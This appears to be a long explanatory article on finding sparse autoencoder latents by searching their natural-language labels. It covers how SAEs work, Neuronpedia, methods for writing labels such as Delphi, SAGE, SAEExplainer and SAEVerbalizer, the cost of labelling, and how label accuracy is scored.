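# Searching libraries of sparse autoencoder features by description

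## What a feature library is and what a search of it returns

A feature library is a searchable collection of units from inside a neural network, each with a short description in ordinary language. The units come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Each unit is called a latent, or in many sources a feature, and its description is called a label. Another language model usually writes the label. To find where a model represents a concept, such as flattery or open-source software, a user types a few words and gets back the latents whose labels match those words most closely.

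On Neuronpedia, the main public library, one search result consists of a model (Llama3.1-8B), a layer (17), a latent number (28194) and the label "terms and phrases related to open-source software and community collaboration", which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote. Clicking it opens the latent's dashboard, which shows the texts on which the latent is most active, its density (the share of tokens on which it is active at all) and the output words it promotes. The search result doesn't establish whether Llama uses this latent to represent open-source software.

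### Activations, layers and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the main path, the residual stream, as a line from input to output that every layer reads from and writes to. The numbers at any point in the model are its activations there. The same token has a different activation vector at each layer, so an SAE for layer 17 describes only that layer.

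In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the text before it. Jørgensen and Hansen give the example of "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The vectors at "bar" are identical because the sentences differ only after that word. A latent for pubs, if the model has one, could tell the sentences apart only at a later token. So in an activating context, a stretch of text on which a latent's activation is above zero, the active token may not be the word that a searcher expects.

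Each layer also contains neurons, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to label the neurons directly and skip the second network. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They suspect the main cause is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

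Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to unrelated inputs. Bricken and colleagues give an example with a single on/off neuron and four equally common, mutually exclusive inputs, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires on one input only, the model predicts that input's next token correctly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on two of the four, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on two inputs, even without superposition.

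People now disagree about how common mixed neurons are in today's models. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated, from preliminary audits of the model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, calls the work solid but partly overstated, and warns against comparing the estimate directly with the older figure of 1.7% interpretable neurons. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues (2024), found SAE latents much more interpretable than neurons. If Cammarata is right, that gap may be smaller in large recent models, and libraries of labelled neurons are worth reconsidering.

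### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

Write $x$ for an activation vector of $d$ numbers. An SAE has $m$ latents, with $m$ usually much larger than $d$. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the encoder computes one activation value per latent,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big),$$

where ReLU turns every negative number into zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector,

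$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ in the model's activation space. The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the directions and the two bias vectors $b$ are what training adjusts, so as to minimise

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i| .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which pushes the rebuilt vector towards the original. Training on this term alone would be of little use, because a network with more latents than inputs can just copy the original vector. The second term penalises activity, which keeps most latents at zero on any given token. Since the penalty alone would switch every latent off, the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

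In this invented example of the arithmetic, a layer has three neurons, its SAE has four latents, all biases are zero, and the activation vector at some token is $x = (3, 4, 2)$.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder weights | Weights times $x$ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, legal contracts | (1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 0) | −1 | 0 |
| 2, French text | (0, 1, 0) | (−2, 1, 0) | −2 | 0 |
| 3, San Francisco | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 2 |
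| 4, bridges | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 |

Two latents are active, and the decoder returns 2 × (0, 0, 1) + 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 2), the original vector. Activations of 3, 4 and 2 on the first three latents would also rebuild it, but they add up to 9 and the pair's add up to 7, so the sparsity term is lower for the pair. The second neuron is polysemantic because both bridges and French text raise it, and you can't tell from its value of 4 alone which of the two is present.

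In the example, as in real SAEs, a latent can also activate when its feature is absent. A pure "legal contracts" vector, (1, 0, 0), correctly gives latent 1 a value of 1, but it also gives the "bridges" latent a value of 0.6. One remedy is the JumpReLU, which sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. A threshold of 0.9 would remove the false 0.6 and keep the correct 1. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's set of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, uses JumpReLU, and its sparsity term counts the active latents instead of adding up their values.

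I made up the names in the table, as any author would have to, because neither term of the loss refers to meaning and training uses no list of concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore treat an SAE as a set of probes without known labels. (A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. Normally a researcher picks the concept first and trains the probe on labelled examples.) After training an SAE, researchers have to work out what each latent responds to, and they can't be sure beforehand that a given concept will have a latent.

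### From latent to concept, and from concept to latent

*ESSI* (Baker, 2026), a paper on image generators, names two tasks that are easy to confuse. "Feature → concept" means working out which human idea a given latent corresponds to, and "concept → feature" means looking for latents that correspond to a given idea. Labelling a library is the first task, done in bulk and in advance, and searching the library is the second.

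A labelling model starts with an existing latent and nearly always produces some phrase for it, whereas a searcher starts with a concept that may have no latent, or may have thirty. Baker's method finds latents for a concept without using written labels, by comparing activations inside and outside the image regions that show the concept. A search by description takes less work because it matches the concept against labels that have already been written, but any errors in those labels carry over into its results.

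Searching by description is attractive because feature libraries are large. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) argues that the bottleneck has moved from learning latents to finding them, since SAEs now often have hundreds of thousands or millions of latents and people can inspect only a small fraction. The paper's library, for one layer of the small model SmolLM2, holds 36,864 latents. For each one, it stores close to the minimum a searchable library needs: its number, its label, the contexts that activate it most strongly, and an embedding of the label, which is a vector that lets a computer compare phrases by meaning.

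### The four links on which a search depends

To get from a typed description to a claim about the model, four things have to hold:

1. The description matches the label.
2. The label fits the latent: it predicts where the latent is active and where it is not.
3. The latent tracks the concept that the searcher had in mind.
4. The model uses the latent in producing its output.

The third would follow from the first two if the match were exact and the fit perfect, but a search engine accepts phrases that are merely similar, and a labelling model sees only a sample of the latent's activity. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) draw related distinctions in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 studies. They separate three questions, each with its own tests: whether a description predicts a latent's behaviour, whether it identifies a computation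 the model really performs, and whether the latent is useful for some task.

A search by description fails most plainly when a feature has no label to match. Neuronpedia's page for feature 196961 at layer 26 of Gemma-3-27B-IT shows the notice "No Explanations Found", so no description will bring it up. It is a milder problem when several features have similar labels. In the SmolLM2 library, at least five features have labels about decorative symbols that mark menus and lists, so a search for that idea returns several results that are hard to tell apart.

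The same library contains a label that appears to misdescribe its latent. Marcílio-Jr and Eler showed GPT5-mini excerpts in which double angle brackets marked the active tokens. The label for latent 9529 describes tokens "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", which almost certainly refers to the prompt's highlighting rather than anything in the original text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) measured error rates for 300 GPT-4 labels for neurons, all from the best-scoring group. The neurons fired on 64% of the test strings that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the strings that activated the neurons fitted the labels. These figures are for neurons and do not carry over to SAE latents, but they show how inaccurate a confident label can be.

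*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of the third link failing. Latent 1430 responds to a vocabulary of shapes, categories and adverbs of precision. This vocabulary is common in worked solutions, so the latent is active on passages where a model works through a problem step by step, and a reader of those passages might well take it for a latent about reasoning. But it also fires strongly on a description of a sculpture made of a large cube on a wide rectangle. Even a correctly labelled latent may cover only part of a concept, because an SAE can divide the concept among several narrower latents (feature splitting), or a general latent can fail to fire on cases where a more specific one fires instead (feature absorption).

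The fourth link concerns the difference between information that a model contains and information that it uses. To test this, Huang and colleagues ran a model on one input while giving a neuron the value it had on another, then checked whether the output changed as the neuron's label implied. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concepts to the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that standard measures of SAE quality were broadly similar for trained models and for models with random weights, which have learned nothing, so a good score is weak evidence of a learned computation.

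Steering, or changing a latent's activation or adding its direction while the model runs, gives more direct evidence. In May 2024 Anthropic added a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction at every token of its Claude chatbot, which then mentioned the bridge in every answer (Lee, 2024, *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*). But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a controlled edit supports a claim about the edit, and that explaining the unedited model requires more evidence. They discuss a case in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that was inactive until the researchers intervened.

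A latent can also have the wrong label even though it tracks a concept well and the model uses it. A search for the concept then misses that latent, and the searcher never notices. Jørgensen and Hansen offer some evidence that this happens. They labelled Gemma latents using the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and the latents they chose steered the model much better than latents had in an earlier benchmark that relied on Neuronpedia's labels. Better labels probably explain only part of the improvement, since the researchers also screened latents for their effect on output and tuned the steering strength for each one.

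### From neuron labels to Neuronpedia

Automatic labelling is slightly older than SAEs for language models. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to write and score a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model. Huang and colleagues counted about 1,700 labels, or 0.6% of the total, that scored 0.8 or more on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. OpenAI said in its announcement that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, and named polysemantic neurons as one likely obstacle.

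Researchers hoped SAEs would provide better units to label. In 2022, Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* recovered known features from artificial data. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* in September 2023. In October, Bricken and colleagues extracted between 512 and 131,072 latents from the 512 neurons of a one-layer model. Simon Willison's weblog reports that researchers extracted millions of latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and 16 million from GPT-4 in 2024.

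Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for GPT-2 Small's neurons. Lin (2025) recounts in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that it was for a while a game in which players wrote over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 it switched to hosting SAEs. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the labels at that point, and Neuronpedia described them in its launch post as "not currently amazing". By March 2025 the site held 11 models, more than 60 million latents and similar units, and more than 50 million labels.

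Neuronpedia's front page now lists 40 models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and advertises a search over 50 million latents and vectors. The site held more than that in 2025, so the number is probably old or counts only units with labels. In November 2026 its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a further 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million labels from users. Every model on the front page has public weights. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's flagship GPT models are absent because outsiders cannot read their activations.

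The number of layers covered varies between models more than the headline numbers suggest. Llama-3.1-8B has SAEs at all 32 layers. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) lists 14 recently added SAEs that cover one layer each, including one at layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B. Labels also differ in age. In November 2025, Neuronpedia rewrote its Gemma 2 labels with a newer method, but only for selected layers, including five in the 2B model. A search across that model can therefore return both new and old labels, and a result with a better-worded label isn't necessarily a better latent.

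## How the labels in a library are written

Most labels in public feature libraries come from some version of a pipeline that records where each latent is active, shows a language model (the explainer) a sample of those places, and asks it for a short description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes the version that later researchers usually copy or try to beat. The code for that version is available as the Delphi library.

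### From recorded activations to a short description

Delphi first runs the model over 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, and stores the activations of every latent. A latent that hardly ever fires in that sample gives the explainer few or no examples. For each of the others, Delphi picks 40 activating contexts of 32 tokens, and the active tokens can be anywhere in each context.

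These contexts then go into a prompt. Double angle brackets mark each run of active tokens, and a list after each text gives their strengths. One example in the prompt has three texts, with brackets around "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The token strengths in "over the moon" are 5, 6 and 9. The example's answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment".

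The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in the main experiments, must also keep the description short, skip uninformative examples and never mention the brackets. The bracket rule guards against the mistake that probably produced the "double-angle-bracket markup" label in the SmolLM2 library. The explainer also must not list possible interpretations, so a latent that responds to two unrelated things will tend to get a single phrase.

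The contexts are short because longer ones would mean fewer examples or a more expensive explainer. Paulo and colleagues therefore expect poor labels for latents that depend on longer stretches of text. A search by description is unlikely to find a concept that takes a paragraph to establish, such as an unreliable narrator, even if the model has a latent for it.

Most of the other settings matter fairly little. Paulo and colleagues varied them on more than 500 latents and compared fuzzing scores, which measure how well a second model can use the label to tell correctly marked texts from wrongly marked ones. A random label scores 0.51. The median score was 0.73 with 10 examples, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. Asking the explainer to reason step by step didn't help. Labels from a small explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, scored only 0.70, but those from Llama 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human labeller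 scored 0.75 or 0.76. Scores varied much more from latent to latent, because some latents are hard to sum up in a phrase, whoever writes it. Under the standard settings, the middle half of the latents scored between 0.67 and 0.86.

### What a label costs

Paulo and colleagues estimated that labeling a million latents costs about 200 dollars. EleutherAI, the research group behind Delphi, had calculated in July 2024 that one label takes about 960 input tokens and 30 output tokens. At that rate, labeling a million latents cost 160 dollars with GPT-4o mini and 3,400 dollars with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

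The lowest price for labelling has hardly changed since. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) measured 0.02 cents per label, which is again 200 dollars per million, though they used the same GPT-4o mini, now an old model. At the prices they list for newer models, and with EleutherAI's token counts, labelling a million latents would cost about 220 dollars with GPT-5.4-nano and 10,800 with GPT-5.4. Relabelling 50 million latents, roughly what Neuronpedia holds, would cost about 11,000 dollars with GPT-5.4-nano and over half a million with GPT-5.4. This is probably one reason why so many old labels from small models remain in use.

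Labels can cost much more per latent in real projects. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the same pipeline on 540 latents for about 50 dollars, with 5 spent on writing the labels and 45 on scoring them. Writing them cost nearly a cent per label, more than 40 times Delphi's figure. Skipping the scores saves most of the money, but a library's users can't tell reliable labels from guesses without them.

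### Strongest examples or the whole range

The most important choice for later searches is which activating contexts to give the explainer. To show what can go wrong, EleutherAI describes a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it covers many texts on which the latent does not fire, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it excludes "stop" after "won't".

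An explainer given only a latent's strongest activations tends to write narrow, precise labels. When given a sample from the whole range, it writes broader labels, which are sometimes too vague to be useful. Paulo and colleagues give an example of each failure, both from an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The table paraphrases the labels. The detection score measures how well a second model, given the label, picks out the texts that activate the latent.

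| Latent | Examples shown | Label, in short | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffers | Strongest | Buffers that separate or protect things | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Buffers | Whole range | Buffers, zones and cushions, plus "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy" | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | Strongest | Food, often leftovers, and eating, serving or storing it | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | Whole range | Tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity | 0.57 | 0.54 |

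Labels written from examples across the whole range of activation scored slightly higher on average than labels written from only the strongest examples. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 for random samples, 0.77 for equal numbers from each level of activation and 0.73 for the strongest examples. Labels from the strongest examples were better at ruling out texts that did not activate the latent, but worse at recognising texts that did, especially those that activated it weakly.

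The test texts came equally from all ten levels of activation, which puts labels that describe only the top level at a disadvantage. Someone who cares only about strong activation could reasonably prefer these narrow labels. They scored slightly higher on how well an embedding model can use the label to retrieve activating texts, at 0.70 against 0.66 for labels written from random samples. That task is fairly close to what a search engine does.

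Neuronpedia writes its labels from the strongest examples. According to *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025), its version of the Delphi method shows the explainer the top 20 contexts, and its older method shows the top five. A Neuronpedia label is therefore best read as a description of what the latent does when it fires strongly. A search of such labels for "leftovers" would find the food latent, but a search for "Buffy" would miss the buffer latent. Labels written from the whole range of examples would let the search for "Buffy" find the buffer latent, but the search for "leftovers" would miss the food latent, which would wrongly turn up in searches about grammar. So a search may fail only because the explainer saw the wrong 20 or 40 texts.

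The wording of labels also differs between methods. Boggust and colleagues found that labels from the newer Neuronpedia method had a median length of 139 characters, against 55 for the older one. They propose writing labels in a small formal language. Those labels had a median length of 41 characters and did about as well on accuracy tests with GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The language has separate expressions for the exact string "color", for the word in all its forms ("colors", "coloring") and for colour terms in general ("red", "blue"). An English label can easily leave unclear which of the three it means, and a search for colours then returns features of all three kinds.

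### SAGE: an agent that tests its own labels

In the standard pipeline, the explainer gets no feedback on whether its guess was right. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces an agent that tests its guesses, with GPT-5 filling all of the agent's roles. The agent reads the latent's ten strongest contexts, proposes several hypotheses about the latent, and writes a sentence that should activate it if a given hypothesis is true. It then runs the sentence through the model being studied and checks the activation. Depending on the result, it accepts, rejects or rewrites the hypothesis, or keeps it and tries another sentence. If several unrelated hypotheses survive, the final label includes them all.

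One latent in Qwen3-4B had a Neuronpedia label about English negative contractions with "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia's method, using GPT-5 for both. They tested 120 latents, drawing 10 at random from each of four layers in each of three models, and did not filter out the messy ones. Their main measure was generative accuracy. A language model writes new sentences from the label alone, and the score is the share of sentences that push the latent above half of its highest recorded activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, SAGE scored 0.59 and Neuronpedia 0.30. The gain varied a lot between layers. SAGE scored 0.67 to Neuronpedia's 0.12 at one layer of GPT-OSS-20B, but only 0.23 to 0.12 at one layer of Qwen3-4B. With 10 latents per layer, much of that variation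 could be chance. The averages were much closer on the more traditional test of predicting activations on existing text, where SAGE scored 0.71 and Neuronpedia 0.64.

The difference between the two tests isn't surprising, because one relies on writing sentences that activate the latent, which SAGE already does while it works on a label. That test also favours narrow labels, since a label that names one reliable trigger word gets a perfect score even if the latent responds to twenty other words. SAGE's labels are clearly better at describing how to activate a latent, but the evidence that they cover more of what the latent does is weaker.

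Some labels list what the latent does not respond to, which could cause a problem for search. One latent fires on "Darmstadt", "hamstring" and "Armstrong", and its label lists "Amsterdam" and "hamster" as exclusions. A search engine that embeds the whole label may well return this latent to someone looking for hamsters. Storing the exclusions separately would avoid this.

SAGE uses about 26,500 tokens per turn and takes several turns to label a feature, while a standard label takes about 1,000 tokens in total. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a similar but cheaper agent that rewrites each label up to four times. With GPT-4o mini, it cost 0.6 cents per latent, which would come to about $300,000 for a library of 50 million latents.

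Rewriting was tested on many more latents than SAGE was, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. One of the rewrites beat the original label for 64% of latents with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But each original was compared with up to four rewrites. If all five labels were equally good, one of the rewrites would be the best 80% of the time. By that standard, the Gemini and Claude results show little or no benefit from rewriting, and GPT-4o mini's original labels were better than its average rewrite.

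Repairing an individual label can still matter to a search. One Gemma latent had a label about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The agent's rewrites added that the text was informal French, which anyone searching for French would need to know.

### SAEExplainer: a label writer trained on real activations

Agents test every label as they write it, which takes a lot of computation. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests labels during training instead, so that each label afterwards takes a single pass. The label writer is an instruction-tuned version of the model under study, and it never receives the latent's activating contexts. Its prompt contains a placeholder token, where the method adds the latent's direction to the writer's own activations, scaling the direction to match their size.

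Training begins with imitation. The writer learns to reproduce Neuronpedia's labels for 10,000 to 40,000 latents, depending on the layer. It then proposes six labels for each of several thousand other latents, and another language model writes four short texts from each label. The score of a label $e$ is the highest activation that any of its texts produces,

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T(e)} a(t),$$

where $T(e)$ is the set of four texts and $a(t)$ is the latent's activation on text $t$. The highest-scoring label becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is normally the best of those that score at least 15% lower, so it is often a plausible label that doesn't quite work. Direct preference optimisation, a standard training method, then makes the preferred label more likely relative to the rejected one. A second round repeats the process with new candidates.

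He and colleagues tested the result on 300 unseen latents per layer. They compared it with Neuronpedia's default labels from GPT-4o mini and with the site's labels from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives generative accuracy in percent.

| Model and layer | GPT-4o mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 27.8 | 49.3 | 49.4 | 54.5 |
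| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 25 | 27.9 | 46.7 | 49.7 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 16.2 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 26.6 |

SAEExplainer has the best score in every row, but on the two smaller models, GPT-5 and Claude already achieve most of its improvement over the default labels. On Llama, its lead over Claude is under three points. He and colleagues report an error margin of nearly four points either way for a similar comparison, so that lead could be noise. The new training makes more of a difference on Gemma 2 27B.

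The improvement from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 seems to conflict with the Delphi result that a better explainer barely helps, but the two tests used different models and different measures, and Neuronpedia may have used a different prompt for the newer labels. When a latent on Neuronpedia has labels from several explainers, the GPT-5 or Claude label is the one to read first.

Generative accuracy is very close to what SAEExplainer trains on, so a separate test with people is useful. Three annotators each read a label and chose which of two similar texts would activate the latent. Out of 50 latents, they averaged 43.7 correct with SAEExplainer's labels, 40.7 with Claude's, 37.3 with GPT-5's and 31.0 with Neuronpedia's default labels. Guessing would average 25, so the default labels helped only modestly.

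He and colleagues took the tenth of latent pairs with the least similar directions and counted how many had labels in the most similar tenth. The figure was 15.9% with Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% with Claude's and 3.7% with SAEExplainer's. If labels were unrelated to directions, it would be 10%. A lower figure is better for search because the results then contain fewer unrelated latents with near-identical descriptions.

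Neuronpedia labeled one Gemma latent as coding syntax and web development, but a text written from that label did not activate it. SAEExplainer labeled the same latent as the Dart programming language and its core library, and a text written from that label activated it at 135.5, well above the previous recorded maximum of 80.6. With Neuronpedia's label, a search for "web development" would return this latent, and a search for "Dart" would probably miss it.

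The preference stage drops any latent for which no candidate label gets the activation above a set threshold, and any for which all six candidates score within 10% of one another. The writer therefore gets no correction on latents that its early labels miss completely, where correction would probably help most. For the 300 test latents, He and colleagues describe no such filter, so the table should include hard cases.

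Rewarding the highest activation also pulls labels towards the strongest triggers, as does showing an explainer only the top contexts. When the writer could choose from more candidates per latent, generative accuracy rose, but the labels became worse at describing the latent's effect on the model's output. He and colleagues accept this as a trade-off between high activation and broad meaning.

### SAEVerbalizer: a label from the latent's direction

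Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, independently developed a similar method. They add a latent's direction to a model's activations and have the model describe it. They use Gemma 3, end the prompt with "The target concept is:", and add the direction at the layer the SAE was trained on. Fine-tuning changes only the part of the model after that layer. Natural language autoencoders do something comparable for a whole activation vector.

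SAEVerbalizer has no preference stage, so its quality depends entirely on the labels it learns from. Meng and colleagues first checked by hand 200 random latents from an SAE for layer 31 of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the contexts that activated the latent most strongly had no clear pattern. For the other 45, Neuronpedia's label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22, so only 11.5% of the latents had both a coherent pattern and an accurate label. That figure is discouraging for anyone searching that layer, but it covers only one layer of one SAE, and Meng and colleagues judged coherence themselves.

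Meng and colleagues therefore built a filter for clean latents. A language model, Qwen3-30B, is given each latent's label and up to 12 marked contexts. It rates the consistency of the pattern and the specificity of the label from 1 to 5, and decides whether the label fits each context. Latents that score at least 3 on both ratings and whose labels fit at least 75% of the contexts get a stricter check on eight contexts. To be used as training data, a latent must then score at least 4 on both ratings, and its label must fit at least 87.5% of the contexts. A "gold" test set requires a 5 on both ratings. Meng and colleagues reviewed 50 of the pairs that passed and found them generally sound.

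The filter removes most of the library. For layer 31, Meng and colleagues set aside 2,200 latents for tests and had fewer than 24,000 left for training, so fewer than one in ten of the SAE's roughly 262,000 latents passed, which fits the hand check. Low-numbered latents, which training prioritises in these SAEs, passed more often. When a search of this family of SAEs returns several similar results, it may be worth opening the low-numbered ones first.

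Meng and colleagues tested SAEVerbalizer by asking a language model whether SAEVerbalizer's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version, for layer 16 of the 27B model, agreed for 52% of unseen latents that met the training standard and 56% of gold latents. Agreement was 80.5% for low-numbered gold latents. Without fine-tuning, the same model's labels agreed only 1% to 3% of the time. Agreement was much lower for smaller models and later layers, falling to about 5% near the end of the 1B model.

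These figures are hard to compare with SAEExplainer's, because Meng and colleagues did not compare their labels with any other label writer's, and because agreement is a lenient test in which the judge accepts a broader, narrower or closely associated concept as a match. When the two labels disagree, SAEVerbalizer's is not always the wrong one. One latent's strongest token was consistently "forever", which SAEVerbalizer named exactly, while Neuronpedia's label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states". More importantly, every latent in the main tests had passed the filter, so the results give little evidence about the majority that failed it, which a search of the full library also covers.

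The method is attractive because it needs no text after training. The best version labeled a different SAE for the same layer, with about 65,000 latents, without retraining. Its labels agreed with Neuronpedia's for 64% of the latents that met the training standard. In principle, it could also label latents too rare to have any activating contexts. Meng and colleagues didn't try this, and there would be no activating text to check the labels against.

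## How the accuracy of a label is measured

Researchers usually score a label by giving it to a second language model, the scorer, along with some texts, and checking how well the scorer can identify where the latent was active. The score also depends on the scorer and the choice of texts, so a label that scores 0.9 can still mislead a searcher, and a careful label can score poorly.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

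OpenAI introduced simulation, the oldest of the methods, in 2023 to score its neuron labels. The scorer uses the label to predict how strongly the neuron or latent activates on each token of a text. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random guesses.

In an invented example, suppose a latent fires on "stop" after "don't", and the text is "please don't stop now", with each word as one token. The true activations are 0, 0, 8 and 0. If the scorer predicts 0, 2, 10 and 0, the correlation between predicted and true activations is 0.98. If it predicts 10 on "don't" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is −0.33, even though it correctly predicted that the text activates the latent.

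*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* argues that a test of SAE labels doesn't need this much detail. A latent is zero on nearly every token, so most of the variation is in whether it is active at all. Paulo and colleagues therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier and test how well it separates texts that activate the latent from texts that don't.

In detection, the scorer gets the label and five whole texts in random order. It answers 1 for each text it predicts will activate the latent and 0 for each of the others. The score is the share of correct answers. In the main experiments, each latent had 100 activating texts and 100 others, so random guessing scores about 0.5.

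Fuzzing works the same way, except that each text has some tokens marked, correctly or incorrectly, and the scorer judges whether every marked token fits the label.

The sample answers in the two prompts are not quite consistent. Both use a label about American football positions, especially the tight end. In the detection prompt, a text about a defensive end counts as a non-match, but in the fuzzing prompt, a mark on "end" in "Defensive end" counts as correct. The scorer therefore gets mixed instructions about how broadly to read a label.

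A label can score well on one test and badly on the other. One latent in Gemma 2 9B fires on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because Magento…", and its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label's fuzzing score is 0.90, because a marked "is" clearly fits the description. Its detection score is only 0.43, because almost any English text contains such a verb and the label doesn't specify which texts count. A high fuzzing score with a low detection score usually means that the label describes the right tokens but not the contexts in which the latent fires on them.

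Simulation tests more strictly than fuzzing whether a label predicts where in a text a latent activates. A latent labeled as responding to web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required telling a marked link from other marked text, which is easy, while simulation required the harder task of predicting which parts of a link the latent responds to. Someone searching for latents that respond to web addresses probably wouldn't care which parts those are.

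### Surprisal and embedding

The other two scores don't require the scorer to answer questions. For surprisal, a base model (one without instruction training) reads the label followed by a text, and the researcher records how probable the model finds the text. The researcher then repeats this with the uninformative label "Various unrelated sentences". The value of the real label $z$ for the text $x$ is the difference

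$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid z_0),$$

where $z_0$ is the uninformative label. A good label should make activating texts less surprising and do little for the rest. The score is the AUROC of $v$: the chance that a random activating text has a higher value than a random non-activating one. Here too, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

For the embedding score, a small model turns each text and the label, phrased as a search query, into vectors. The score is again an AUROC, calculated from the similarity between the label's vector and each text's. Paulo and colleagues used a model with 400 million parameters, and one with 7 billion did not score much better.

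The embedding score suits labels about topics better than labels about grammar. One latent fires on "plus", and its label describes logical operators and conjunctions. With that label, the scorer correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, and the simulation score was 0.73. The embedding score was 0.43, because a sentence about potato bread doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions, even if it starts with "Plus". Another latent, with a label about words for movement and progression, scored 0.74 for embedding and 0.04 for simulation. Most of the activating texts mentioned movement, but the scorer picked the wrong tokens.

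All five scores concern the texts that activate a latent. Intervention scoring, also from Paulo and colleagues, instead tests a label against the latent's effect on the model's output.

### What the scores cost and how well they agree with people

The table gives Paulo and colleagues' estimates of the cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each. The first three methods use Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The last column gives the rank correlation with human ratings.

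| Score | What the scorer does | How the number is computed | Cost | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts an activation for every token | Correlation with the true activations | $3,600 or $18,700 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Says whether a text activates the latent | Share correct | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Says whether the marked tokens fit the label | Share correct | $676 | 0.69 |
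| Surprisal | Reads the text after the label | AUROC of the gain in probability | – | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Turns label and text into vectors | AUROC of their similarity | $50 | 0.32 |

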